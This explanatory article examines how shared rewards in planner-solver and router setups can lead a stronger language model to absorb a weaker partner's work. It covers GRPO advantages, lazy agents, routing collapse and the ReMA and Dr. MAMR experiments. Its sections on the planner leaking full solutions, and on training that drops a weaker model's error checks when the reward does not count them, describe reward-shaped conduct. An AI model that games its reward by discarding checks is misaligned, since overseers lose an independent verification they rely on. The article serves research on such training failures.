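# When a stronger AI model takes over a weaker partner's work

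## What it means for a stronger model to take over a weaker one's work

Many AI systems split a task between a stronger and a weaker language model. A large model may write a plan for a small one to carry out, or a lead model may hand parts of a job to cheaper helpers. Developers build such pairs to save money or time, and sometimes to have a second model check the first one's work. They then often train or tune the pair on a single measure of success, such as whether the final answer is right. Role takeover, a descriptive term for something papers call by several names, happens when the stronger model comes to do work that the designers assigned to the weaker one, while the weaker one stays in the system and contributes little. "Strong" and "weak" refer to success on the task, regardless of model size, so a small model trained on tax law may be the strong model on a tax question. The capability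 gap is the difference between the two models' success rates on the same piece of work.

A strong planner and a weaker solver might work together on mathematics problems. The planner should break each problem into steps, and the solver should do the steps. Both receive a reward based only on the final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the problem is to find how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. Under the intended split, the planner would ask for a count of the letters and their repeats, and the solver would do the counting and the arithmetic. After a takeover, the planner's message would contain the formula, the numbers and the result, and the solver's message would be empty or repeat the planner's result.

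*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of a takeover. The planner noted seven letters, with L occurring twice, and calculated 7!/2! = 2520. The solver returned a blank. The planner then wrote the marker that ends the discussion, and the solver gave 2520 as the answer. The right answer is 1260, because E also occurs twice. In a companion transcript, from a system trained to counter this behaviour, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the solver found both pairs and calculated 1260. In each case, the planner and solver were the same model given different instructions, so neither was more capable. The transcripts therefore show what a takeover looks like, but not whether a stronger partner makes one more likely. Much of the published evidence has this limitation, so for each result it matters which model was stronger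 and which one the developers trained.

### Shared rewards and advantages

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a program or another model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. A shared reward is one score for the joint result, given to every model or role that took part. If one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, the shared score doesn't show which of them earned it, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, illustrate it with four agents on a grid, where all four collect the reward after two of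 them clear the target.

Most training procedures do not use the raw reward. They subtract a baseline from it, and the difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it less noisy. The question is where to get the baseline. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to predict it, typically one about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question and uses their average. The formula is:

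advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their average. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a version with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the calculation short. Suppose the planner and solver try one problem five times.

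| Attempt | Planner's message | Solver's message | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full solution | Copies the answer | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Full solution | Copies the answer | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Outline | Correct calculation | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Outline | Correct calculation | 1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | Outline | Arithmetic error | 0 | −2 |

The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = +0.5, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = −2. If all five attempts had succeeded, or all five had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the group would have contributed nothing to the reward signal.

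In *DeepSeekMath*, every token (word or word fragment) of an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt. ReMA, the planner-solver system that produced the blank in the ELLIPSE transcript, extends this to a conversation by applying the final score to every turn. In the example, the solver therefore receives +0.5 whether it copies the planner's answer or calculates the correct answer itself. The planner's full solutions average +0.5 and its outlines average about −0.33, so an update on this group makes full solutions more probable, even though the outlines worked two times out of three.

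Five attempts are too few to support a conclusion. Over many groups, the push toward having the planner do everything depends on how much more often the pair succeeds that way, and on whether the reward also counts cost. But even rare errors by the solver matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards vary little. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. In a group of that size, if each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, a single failure would get an advantage of about −7.9.

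### Three things that developers can optimize

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while its partner learns. Developers of a pair of models can train the strong model, train the weak model, or tune the rule that allocates work between them, and the pressure towards takeover works differently in each case.

If only the strong planner learns, the solver stays fixed, and the planner can increase its reward either by writing plans that the solver follows more reliably or by writing plans that leave the solver nothing to do. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained planners against a frozen solver. Part of the reward came from a model that graded each plan, and on programming tasks one of its five criteria was "non-leakage", which marked a plan down for including the finished program. The paper also measured how much more often the solver succeeded with the plan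 than without it. That comparison rewards useful plans but doesn't protect against takeover, because a plan containing the whole correct answer would score very well on it. On mathematics, the criteria included correct calculation but not leakage, although final answers were removed from the example plans used to train the grader.

The mathematics results of Han and colleagues suggest that a solver may add little. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the trained planner and its frozen solver together answered 69.2% of the problems correctly. The trained planner alone answered 70.2%, so removing the solver would not have reduced accuracy. However, the planner and solver came from the same model family, so the experiment had no designed capability gap. A solver that did its own calculations under good guidance could also produce much the same figures as one that only transcribed.

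If the weak model is trained too, a takeover can become more or less likely. Training may make the weak model better at its job, which narrows the gap between the models and weakens the reason for a takeover. It may also teach the weak model to contribute less. On a shared reward, an error by the weak model lowers the score for both, while a blank does not lower it when the partner has already solved the problem. Some designs train only the smaller model. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes AI-SearchPlanner, in which a small planner learns what to look up and in what order, and a large frozen model such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 answers the question. Because the large model is frozen, it cannot learn to do the planner's job. A takeover would have to start with the planner, which might learn to search less and leave the large model to answer from memory.

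A stronger model can take over a weaker one's work without either model changing, if the rule that allocates queries between them changes. A router picks one model for each query before any model answers. A cascade lets the weaker model answer first and calls the stronger one only if that answer looks inadequate. In both, takeover means that the weaker model gives the final answer to a smaller share of queries. This kind of takeover is the easiest to undo, since resetting a threshold may be enough.

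Orchestrators are harder to classify. An orchestrator is a lead agent that divides a task and hands parts to subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) breaks its job into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. An orchestrator that never creates a subagent has taken over all the work. When the orchestrator is the strong model, training changes both how well it does the work and how much it delegates, and the two effects are difficult to separate from outside. Zhang regards Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot reports that it runs up to 100 subagents in one version and 300 in the next. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in their coding products,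 Codex and Claude Code, but do not say in their public documents whether they train for coordination.

### The lazy agent problem

Researchers encountered this problem before anyone trained teams of language models. Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of simulated soccer players to score goals. When a single controller ran both players, it used only one of them. With no defenders, one player could score alone, so the idle teammate did not hurt the result. Sharing parts of the players' networks, or their stored past experience, encouraged both to take part. Against one opponent, however, the players still relied on individual attacks and did not learn to pass.

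Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the phenomenon in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They studied two agents that learn from one team reward. If one agent finds a useful way of acting first, the other still has to explore by trying moves that may turn out badly, and this gets in the first agent's way. The team's reward drops whenever the second agent explores, so training discourages it from exploring, and it never learns. A capability gap can therefore open up between two learners that started out identical, just because one of them got ahead early.

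A footnote in the same paper covers the case where one player is already better. In a hypothetical two-player soccer team with goals as the team reward, the weaker player's shots are worse on average, and that player learns to avoid shooting. Sunehag and colleagues credit the point to Hausknecht and did not test it themselves, but it is the closest precedent for the planner and solver above.

Their remedy was to estimate the team's expected future reward as a sum of terms, one for each agent, and to learn the terms from the team reward alone:

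Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 has seen, what it does) + Q₂(what agent 2 has seen, what it does)

Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. Across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of each, agents trained this way did much better than a central controller or agents that learned separately from the team reward. But in the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, where the agents carry objects back to base, training still produced a lazy agent unless the two agents also shared weights.

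A lazy agent contributes little to a jointly trained team but still receives the team's reward. This overlaps with role takeover, but either can occur without the other. A frozen solver cannot learn to be lazy, but a planner that learns to do everything can still take over its work. If a lazy agent's share of the work goes undone, no other agent has taken over its role.

### What a takeover costs, and when it costs nothing

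The most obvious cost is money. When the strong model does everything, the user still pays for calls to the weak model, and now pays the strong model's higher price for the long calculations as well as the plan.

When a stronger model takes over all the work, the team loses the benefit of working in parallel, even if that model is excellent. In Fetch, the team earns 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it home, and it does best when one agent collects while the other returns. If one agent is idle, the other has to finish the round trip before it can pick up the next object.

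A takeover can also discard an ability that isn't visible in the overall scores. In Checkers, another task designed by Sunehag and colleagues, one player earns the team 10 points for eating an apple and loses it 10 for eating a lemon, while a second player earns or loses only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the team does best when the second player, who looks a tenth as valuable, eats the lemons and leaves the apples to the first. Each lemon then loses the team 1 point instead of 10. Similarly, a small language model might have specialist training or access to records that a large one lacks. If the large model learns to answer without consulting it, the answers no longer draw on that knowledge.

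When a stronger model takes over a weaker one's work, the pair also loses an independent check. The planner in the ELLIPSE transcript overlooked the second E. A solver that counted the letters itself, rather than copying the planner's total, could have caught the mistake. This loss is easy to miss in testing because accuracy stays the same on problems the planner gets right. It is most serious when the weaker model's only job is to check.

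Takeover is not a fault in every system. *PilotRL* (2025) compared a single model that both plans and executes with a planner and an executor trained separately from the same base model, and the separated version performed 5.63% worse. Since the two parts were equally capable, the division of labour itself seems to have caused the drop. The evidence is more mixed when one model is stronger than the other. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of planner-executor pairs, finds that the planner's quality matters more than the executor's, and that the choice of executor makes relatively little difference when the planner is strong. Yet Gemini-2.5-pro planning for the weaker Gemini-2.0-flash scored only around 50%, while most pairs reached about 65% or more. A designer could take that as a reason to find a better executor or to let the planner do the work.

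If the strong model can do the whole job at an acceptable price, and nobody needs the weak one as a check, taking over is efficient. It then makes sense to remove the weak model from the system. Otherwise the operators keep paying for it, and they may go on relying on a second opinion that they no longer get.

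## When a shared reward makes taking over pay: a worked example

A small invented model shows when a shared reward favours takeover. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. A strong and a weak model share a task, and one step of it could go to either. The strong model gets the step right with probability s and the weak model with probability w. To delegate the step, the strong model has to describe it in a message. With probability h the message leaves out something essential, and the step fails. The step costs cS if the strong model does it and cW if the weak one does. The reward is 1 for a right answer, minus a price k for each unit of cost, so the average rewards are:

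takeover: s − k × cS

delegation: w(1 − h) − k × cW

Takeover pays when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

s − w(1 − h) > k(cS − cW)

The left side is the strong model's extra success, and the right side is the reward penalty for its extra cost. Suppose s = 0.9, h = 0.05, cS = 1 and cW = 0.1. The table shows the result for three weak models.

| Weak model's success, w | Success after the handoff | Gain from takeover when k = 0 | Price k above which delegation pays |
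|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.235 | 0.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.8075 | 0.0925 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

If the reward depends only on the final answer, k is zero and takeover earns more in every row. Delegation would then earn more only if the weak model's success rate were above 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947, which is higher than the strong model's own. Because cS is 1, k is the cost of one strong-model attempt as a share of the value of a right answer. With w = 0.7, delegation earns more only if a right answer is worth less than about 3.8 times the cost of a strong-model attempt. With w = 0.85, the limit rises to about 9.7 times.

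In the last row, the two models are equally capable, but taking over still raises the shared reward slightly because the handoff loses information. Copies of one model can also become lazy because of how GRPO calculates its loss over several turns, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### How realistic the numbers are

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use a theorem, the data processing inequality, to argue that handoffs lose information. If one model writes a message using only what is in its context, the message cannot hold more information about the right answer than the context did. A single model with the full context can therefore do at least as well as a partner that reads only the message. *PACE* (2026) notes that this assumes both systems have the same budget of reasoning tokens and the single model's reasoning does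 not get worse as its context grows.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured the loss on a bookkeeping task. One copy of the model gpt-oss-20b processed twelve transactions, then wrote a note that a fresh copy used to process the next five. After allowing for the benefit of a shorter context, Anchan and Sen estimated that notes of 137, 183 and 255 tokens lowered the chance of success by about 7%, 4% and 1.5%. An h of 0.05 falls inside that range, but the estimates are rough. For the 183-token notes, the data fit anything from no loss to about 16%. Both copies were equally capable, so the figures don't show what happens when a strong model writes for a weak one.

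*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models with a real capability gap and trained neither model. The agents had to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. When Claude Opus 4.7 started a task and the weaker Haiku 4.5 finished it, they solved 65.6% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.51. Opus alone solved 75.8% of them for $0.85. The extra 10.2 percentage points cost $0.34 per task, so letting Opus finish pays if a fixed bug is worth more than about $3.33. GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker Luna together solved 81.0% for $0.41, while Sol alone solved 85.8% for $0.47, so the break-even value for that pair was $1.25. Most companies would value a fixed bug at far more than either amount, so a reward that priced computing accurately would still have favoured takeover on these tasks.

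### How training widens the gap

The takeover condition says which choice earns more, but not how quickly training moves towards it. Suppose that the strong model takes over with probability p, and that an adjustable score inside the model sets p. The average reward is p times the takeover reward plus (1 − p) times the delegation reward, so raising p by a small amount raises the average by that amount times the gain. The probability itself responds to the score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is the slope of the S-shaped curve that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, the direction and strength of the push that training applies to the score:

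push on the score = p(1 − p) × gain from takeover

With the gain of 0.235, the push is about 0.002 when p is 1%, 0.021 when p is 10% and 0.059 when p is 50%. Takeover therefore starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as p nears 100%.

The same factor makes a completed takeover slow to reverse. Even if the weak model later becomes the better choice, the strong model rarely delegates, so training has few chances to reward delegation. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) worked out the recovery time for a router choosing between two parts of a network. If the better part has a steady advantage and the router is trained with ordinary gradient updates, the recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to that part's starting probability. By their formula, a choice that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts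 at 10%. Under another update rule in the paper, it would take only about twice as long.

The weak model also learns less as p rises, since it only attempts the step when the strong model delegates. Its average update shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. This matters most when k is high enough that the weak model's progress could make delegation the better choice. At k = 0.15, takeover earns 0.10 more than delegation if w is 0.70, but delegation earns more once w passes about 0.81. Suppose the weak model needs 10,000 attempts to improve that much. That takes about 11,000 rounds of training if the strong model takes over 10% of the time, and 100,000 rounds if it takes over 90% of the time. The same two models with the same reward could therefore end up delegating or not, depending on how much work the weak model got at the start.

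But delegation doesn't guarantee useful practice. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to write a harness, the setup in which a second model works, and trains the second model to solve tasks within it. The paper warns that poor guidance can impair the second model and distort the experience it learns from, so bad harnesses and declining ability can reinforce each other.

The weak model can also learn without doing the work, if developers train it on the stronger model's attempts. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models of unequal strength on each other's attempts. With Qwen3-4B and its more capable Instruct version, both models improved, and the weaker one gained more. Sharing attempts this way would make a model's learning depend less on how much it is used, although the reward would still favour whichever model did the step better.

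### The same feedback in expert networks

Researchers have studied this feedback most closely inside single neural networks. A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks (experts) and a small router that selects which experts process each input. In routing collapse, the router sends nearly everything to a few experts and the others stop learning. The experts usually start out equal, so these results are only an analogy for a strong and a weak language model.

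Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, give a simple version that they describe as illustrative. Each expert improves at a rate proportional to its share of the inputs. Improvement lowers its error, and the router shifts inputs towards experts with lower errors. Suppose one of two experts starts with slightly more than half the inputs and is at least as skilled as the other. Li and colleagues prove that its share then approaches 100%. While it has more than half the inputs, it learns faster, so its lead in skill grows. That lead raises its share, which never falls back to half.

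A capability gap meets only one of the two conditions in that proof. The strong model starts with more skill, but if the weak model starts with most of the work, the weak model gets more practice and might catch up. If the strong model is frozen, it doesn't improve with use, so only the weak model's progress depends on how the work is divided. The proof also assumes that skill can grow without limit, but a success rate can't exceed 100%.

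Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, adds forgetting. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises, while all scores decay towards zero. Two equal experts keep sharing the work unless the reinforcement is more than twice the product of the decay rate and the temperature, which sets how randomly the router chooses. Above that threshold, a small bias can push the router towards one expert, and removing the bias doesn't restore the balance. If the reinforcement is twice the threshold, the router switches back, by Kiselev's formula, only when an opposite bias reaches about a quarter of the reinforcement strength.

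One expert does not always take over all the work when the router and the experts learn together. Xu and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, where every expert can freely adjust its output towards the same target, no expert's share falls to zero in the long run. The combined error shrinks so quickly that the router stops changing before it has excluded any expert. But the remaining share can be very small, and if the experts learn slowly, the work can stay concentrated for a long time. For a pair of language models, this suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether the weak model can reach the strong one's level before training ends.

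Some collapses that look like the result of feedback have another cause. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, studied forecasting networks in which one expert absorbed every input and the others received no training signal. An earlier processing step had removed each input's average and scale, which the router needed to distinguish the inputs. Across 720 runs, the usual fixes to the training process achieved only 10.9% of the improvement that came from giving the router the original data. Similarly, a strong model that cannot identify which steps its partner does well may stop delegating, even if the partner is better at some of them.

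### What makes delegation pay

A deadline can make delegation the better choice, because two models can work at the same time. Suppose a task has two independent steps, both must succeed, each takes either model a minute, and computing is free. A strong model that does both steps succeeds 81% of the time and needs two minutes. If it delegates one step, the pair succeeds about 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.665) but finishes in one minute. With a deadline of 90 seconds, takeover earns nothing. Without a deadline, delegation still earns more if each minute reduces the reward by more than about 0.21.

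The time a second worker saves depends on the task. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) adapts Amdahl's law, a formula for the speed-up from dividing work among processors. If 40% of a job must happen in sequence and two equally fast workers split the rest, they can finish at most 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast as one worker. Rewarding parallel work directly is riskier than rewarding speed because, as Zhang notes, an orchestrator can collect the bonus by creating subagents that do nothing useful.

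Delegation can also earn a higher reward when only the weak model has the information a step requires. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tests models on a lookup task in which one agent knows an error code and another holds a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions. The manual is balanced between the two answers, so an agent without it would guess right about half the time. In the worked example, that would lower s to 0.5, and delegation at 0.665 would earn more even without a penalty for cost. But this advantage lasts only while the strong model lacks the information. If the weak model could send the whole manual in one message, the strong model could do every later lookup itself. The weak model is more likely to keep its role if the information is too large to send, changes constantly or is private.

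A weaker partner may lower the result even when the strong model cannot replace it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave pairs of models mazes that the stronger model could not solve alone. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 and a weaker model scored below o3's own level. With GPT-4.1-mini as the partner, the average score was 0.77 when o3 started the conversation and 0.62 when the weaker model did. In one example where the weaker model started, o3 partly copied its partner's style of communication and didn't try to establish the complete map. The weak model's success rate in the formula therefore depends on how the pair communicates and isn't a fixed property of that model.

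A hard limit on how much the strong model can do leaves some work for the weak one, regardless of the reward. If the strong model may do only 30% of the steps, the weak model does the other 70% and continues to learn from them. The strong model then gets the most reward by taking the steps where its advantage is largest, which is often what the designers wanted.

A long context can also limit how much work a strong model should take over. In the bookkeeping experiment of Anchan and Sen, a single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. A chain of fresh copies, each handling five transactions, reached the right final balance on 64% of 20-step ledgers, against 49% for the single agent. On 100-step ledgers the figures were 10% and zero. In the worked example, delegation gives the higher reward once s falls below 0.665,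 even if cost is ignored. The single agent's success rate per step fell below that level somewhere between 20,000 and 36,000 tokens. A strong model that keeps absorbing work in one conversation may therefore reach a point where it should delegate again. But it could instead clear its context and continue alone, so these results support using fresh contexts more than they support using weak models.

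### Checks that the reward doesn't count

If the weak model's job is to check the strong model's work, the value of checking depends on whether the reward counts the errors it prevents. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time. A check lowers the reward by 0.1k, where k is the penalty rate, and finds half of the strong model's mistakes, which the strong model then corrects with no further penalty. The true success rate rises to 95%. If the scoring program detects every mistake, the check adds 0.05 to the average reward before the penalty, so it is worth keeping when k is below 0.5. If the program detects only one mistake in five, the check adds 0.01 and is worth keeping only when k is below 0.1.

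If the program detects none of these mistakes, the check adds nothing to the reward. This can happen when the score comes from software tests and the check looks for security flaws that the tests don't cover. If the reward includes any deduction for running the check, dropping it raises the reward. If there is no deduction, the reward still gives no reason to keep it. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems coordinating AI agents should follow Bayesian principles, gives the same reasoning as a rule from decision theory, that information is worth acquiring only if its expected value exceeds its cost. In training, the reward defines the value of the information a check provides.

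Serious but rare errors are a harder case because a score designed to count them may still miss them. If an error occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing one. In nearly all groups, the check therefore appears to add work without any benefit.

### Where the calculation could mislead

The calculation assumes that the strong model can see the step and do it. If only the weak model has the necessary tools or permissions, s may be close to zero, however capable the strong model is on other tasks. A success rate from a general benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the delegated step.

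The example also assumes that takeover happens at least occasionally during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If instructions keep p, the probability of takeover, at 0.1% per attempt, a group of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including a takeover, and a short training run might never produce one. However, takeover can also develop gradually. If the planner makes its hints slightly more complete each time and each addition helps the solver, the reward can shift those hints from an outline to a full solution.

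The price in the reward must also match the true cost. *Harness-Bench* (2026) lists prices for GPT-5.6 Sol that are 17 to 20 times those of Luna, but in tests by Ganz and colleagues, Sol cost only about 8 times as much per task. Opus cost only about twice as much as Haiku, which needed 80 steps on average, compared with 31 for Opus. The 10-to-1 ratio in the worked example is therefore close to the GPT pair's ratio but far above the Claude pair's. With the Claude ratio and everything else unchanged, delegation at w = 0.7 would need a price above about 0.53 instead of 0.26. Price ratios also vary widely among newer models. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists October 2026 prices per million output tokens of $50 for GPT-6 Astra, $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.60 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

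Charging per token doesn't solve this, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and stored. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) puts the price of rereading stored text at a tenth of the normal input price. Switching models partway through a task can lose this discount and leave the new model with a long record to read. When Haiku started a task and passed its full record to Opus, the average cost was $1.61, more than twice the $0.72 for Opus alone. The pair also solved fewer tasks, 69.2% compared with 79.2% for Opus alone. Each later call to Opus cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with a summary written by Haiku, and a reward that charged a flat fee per call wouldn't reflect that difference.

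## Planner and solver trained on one outcome reward

In the worked example, takeover raised the shared reward slightly even when the two models were equally capable. Experiments with language models have mostly tested this situation by using one base model for every role, so a capability gap cannot explain any idleness they find. The most direct evidence concerns ReMA, the system that produced the ELLIPSE transcript. Wan and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later examined it for lazy agents.

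### How ReMA trains the two roles

ReMA works through a mathematics problem as a conversation:

1. The planner reads the problem and writes a message, such as an approach to try or a comment on progress.
2. The solver reads the conversation so far and does the reasoning that the message asks for.
3. They alternate until the planner writes a marker that ends the discussion, and the solver then gives the final answer.
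4. A program checks that answer, and every turn of both roles receives the resulting GRPO advantage.

A turn is one planner message plus the solver's reply. The planner's instructions are to explore approaches, break the solution into steps and reflect on intermediate results. They don't include leaving the calculation to the solver. The solver's instructions are to reason step by step, following what it is given. If the planner has already solved the problem, the solver has no steps left to work through.

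### How the solver went idle

After training, the solver often left its turn blank, or summarized or copied the planner's message. To measure how much a message influenced the next one, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text. They blocked attention to one message at every layer and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. They measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Blocking a blank message changes almost nothing, and blocking a copy changes little because the model can still read the original in the planner's message.

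This measures influence, not usefulness. A wrong calculation that misleads the planner has a large influence, while a careful check that ends in "yes, correct" may have very little.

Before training, both roles influenced the conversation substantially. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained, the solver's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

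| Configuration | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained planner and solver | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Probably Dr. MAMR, the remedy described below | 78.4% |

The last row is an inference from the main results, where Dr. MAMR scores 78.6%, one problem more.

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, too few to show that training did harm. Across seven benchmarks, the average rose from 50.2% for the untrained pair to 52.0% after ReMA training. Someone who watched only the average would have missed that the solver had stopped contributing. The same base model, trained alone with GRPO, averaged 55.1%. The solver's idleness may explain part of that difference, but splitting a problem between two roles may also have lowered the pair's average.

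The instructions against trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence but didn't close it. They told the solver never to reply with a blank and the planner not to focus on calculating the final answer. Because both roles' instructions changed at once, the result doesn't show which change narrowed the gap.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause idleness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's training formula. To stop long conversations from dominating, the formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns:

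weight on each turn = advantage ÷ number of turns

Their theorem compares two attempts that begin the same way and earn the same reward. Training divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, so the shorter attempt produces a larger update at a given turn unless the longer one's undivided update is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. For example, if both attempts succeed with an advantage of +0.5, each turn gets a weight of 0.25 in a two-turn attempt and 0.125 in a four-turn attempt. If the planner solves everything in its first message, the conversation tends to be short, so training would strengthen that behaviour more. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

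When both attempts fail, the paper's formula penalizes the shorter one more, although the paper says that training penalizes it less and that the bias therefore still holds. With an advantage of −2, each turn of the two-turn attempt gets −1 and each turn of the four-turn attempt gets −0.5. This fits the paper's description of an earlier method, Dr. GRPO, which stopped dividing by the number of tokens because doing so favoured short correct answers and needlessly long incorrect ones.

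The correction weakens the explanation considerably, because GRPO balances successes against failures. In a group where 80% of attempts succeed, the weights are:

| Attempt | Turns | Advantage | Weight on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Long, correct | 4 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| Short, wrong | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Long, wrong | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |

If short and long conversations both succeed 80% of the time, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0 for short ones and 0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0 for long ones, so training favours neither length. If half the attempts are short and succeed 70% of the time, and the long half succeeds 90% of the time, the average weight is −0.125 for short conversations and +0.0625 for long ones, so training favours long conversations. In this simple case, the division changes how strongly training favours one length over the other,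 but not which length it favours.

A real bias can return if the number of turns depends on whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose the collaborative style takes three turns when it is right and six when it is wrong, still with 80% success. Its average weight is then about +0.07, so dividing by the number of turns favours collaboration. If it takes six turns when right and three when wrong, the average is about −0.07 and the division works against collaboration. Zhang and colleagues report the length of lazy and non-lazy conversations but don't break it down by success, so the direction of any bias in ReMA is unknown.

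The theorem also does not explain which role goes idle. The conversation takes the same number of turns whether the planner does everything or writes only "solve this" and leaves the whole solution to the solver. Something else must favour the planner. It writes first, so it can finish the problem before the solver contributes. It also decides when the discussion ends, and its original instructions leave it free to calculate. Reversing the order in which they write, or letting the solver end the discussion, would help separate these explanations.

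### Dr. MAMR, the proposed remedy

Dr. MAMR, Zhang and colleagues' modified system, removes the division by the number of turns and adds two signals to the advantage, each with a weight of 0.1.

One signal rewards messages that influence the next one. To measure influence, the procedure deletes a message from the conversation and checks how the probability of the next message changes. It then averages the result over similar messages from other attempts, so that the score depends less on wording. A small model turns each message into a list of numbers, and two messages count as similar if the cosine similarity of their lists is at least 0.9. The printed formula subtracts the log probabilities in an order that gives a message a negative score if it made the next one more likely. That would favour blank messages, so the order is probably a mistake in the paper.

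The other signal concerns restarts. Longer conversations can leave the solver stuck on its own early mistakes, so Dr. MAMR lets it write a marker that discards its previous replies and begins again. The restart earns a reward if hiding the old replies makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

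Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% over seven benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.1% for the model trained alone. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were 62.5% and 58.1%. Nearly half of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes from two small benchmarks: AIME24, where Dr. MAMR solved one more problem out of 30, and AMC23, where it solved three more out of 40.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each part in turn and retested on four benchmarks:

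| System, 7-billion-parameter model | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| No influence signal | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| One model trained alone | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

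The pair does worse on average than one model trained alone if the influence signal is removed or the division is left in. So the division does seem to affect accuracy, whatever the theorem's shortcomings. But removing the division also gives long conversations more total weight and makes the updates larger, and either change could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to idleness. The table gives only accuracy, not how much the solver contributed in each version. Both roles' influence rose during training in the full system, which is expected when the reward includes influence. A removal test would be better evidence that the solver was doing useful work.

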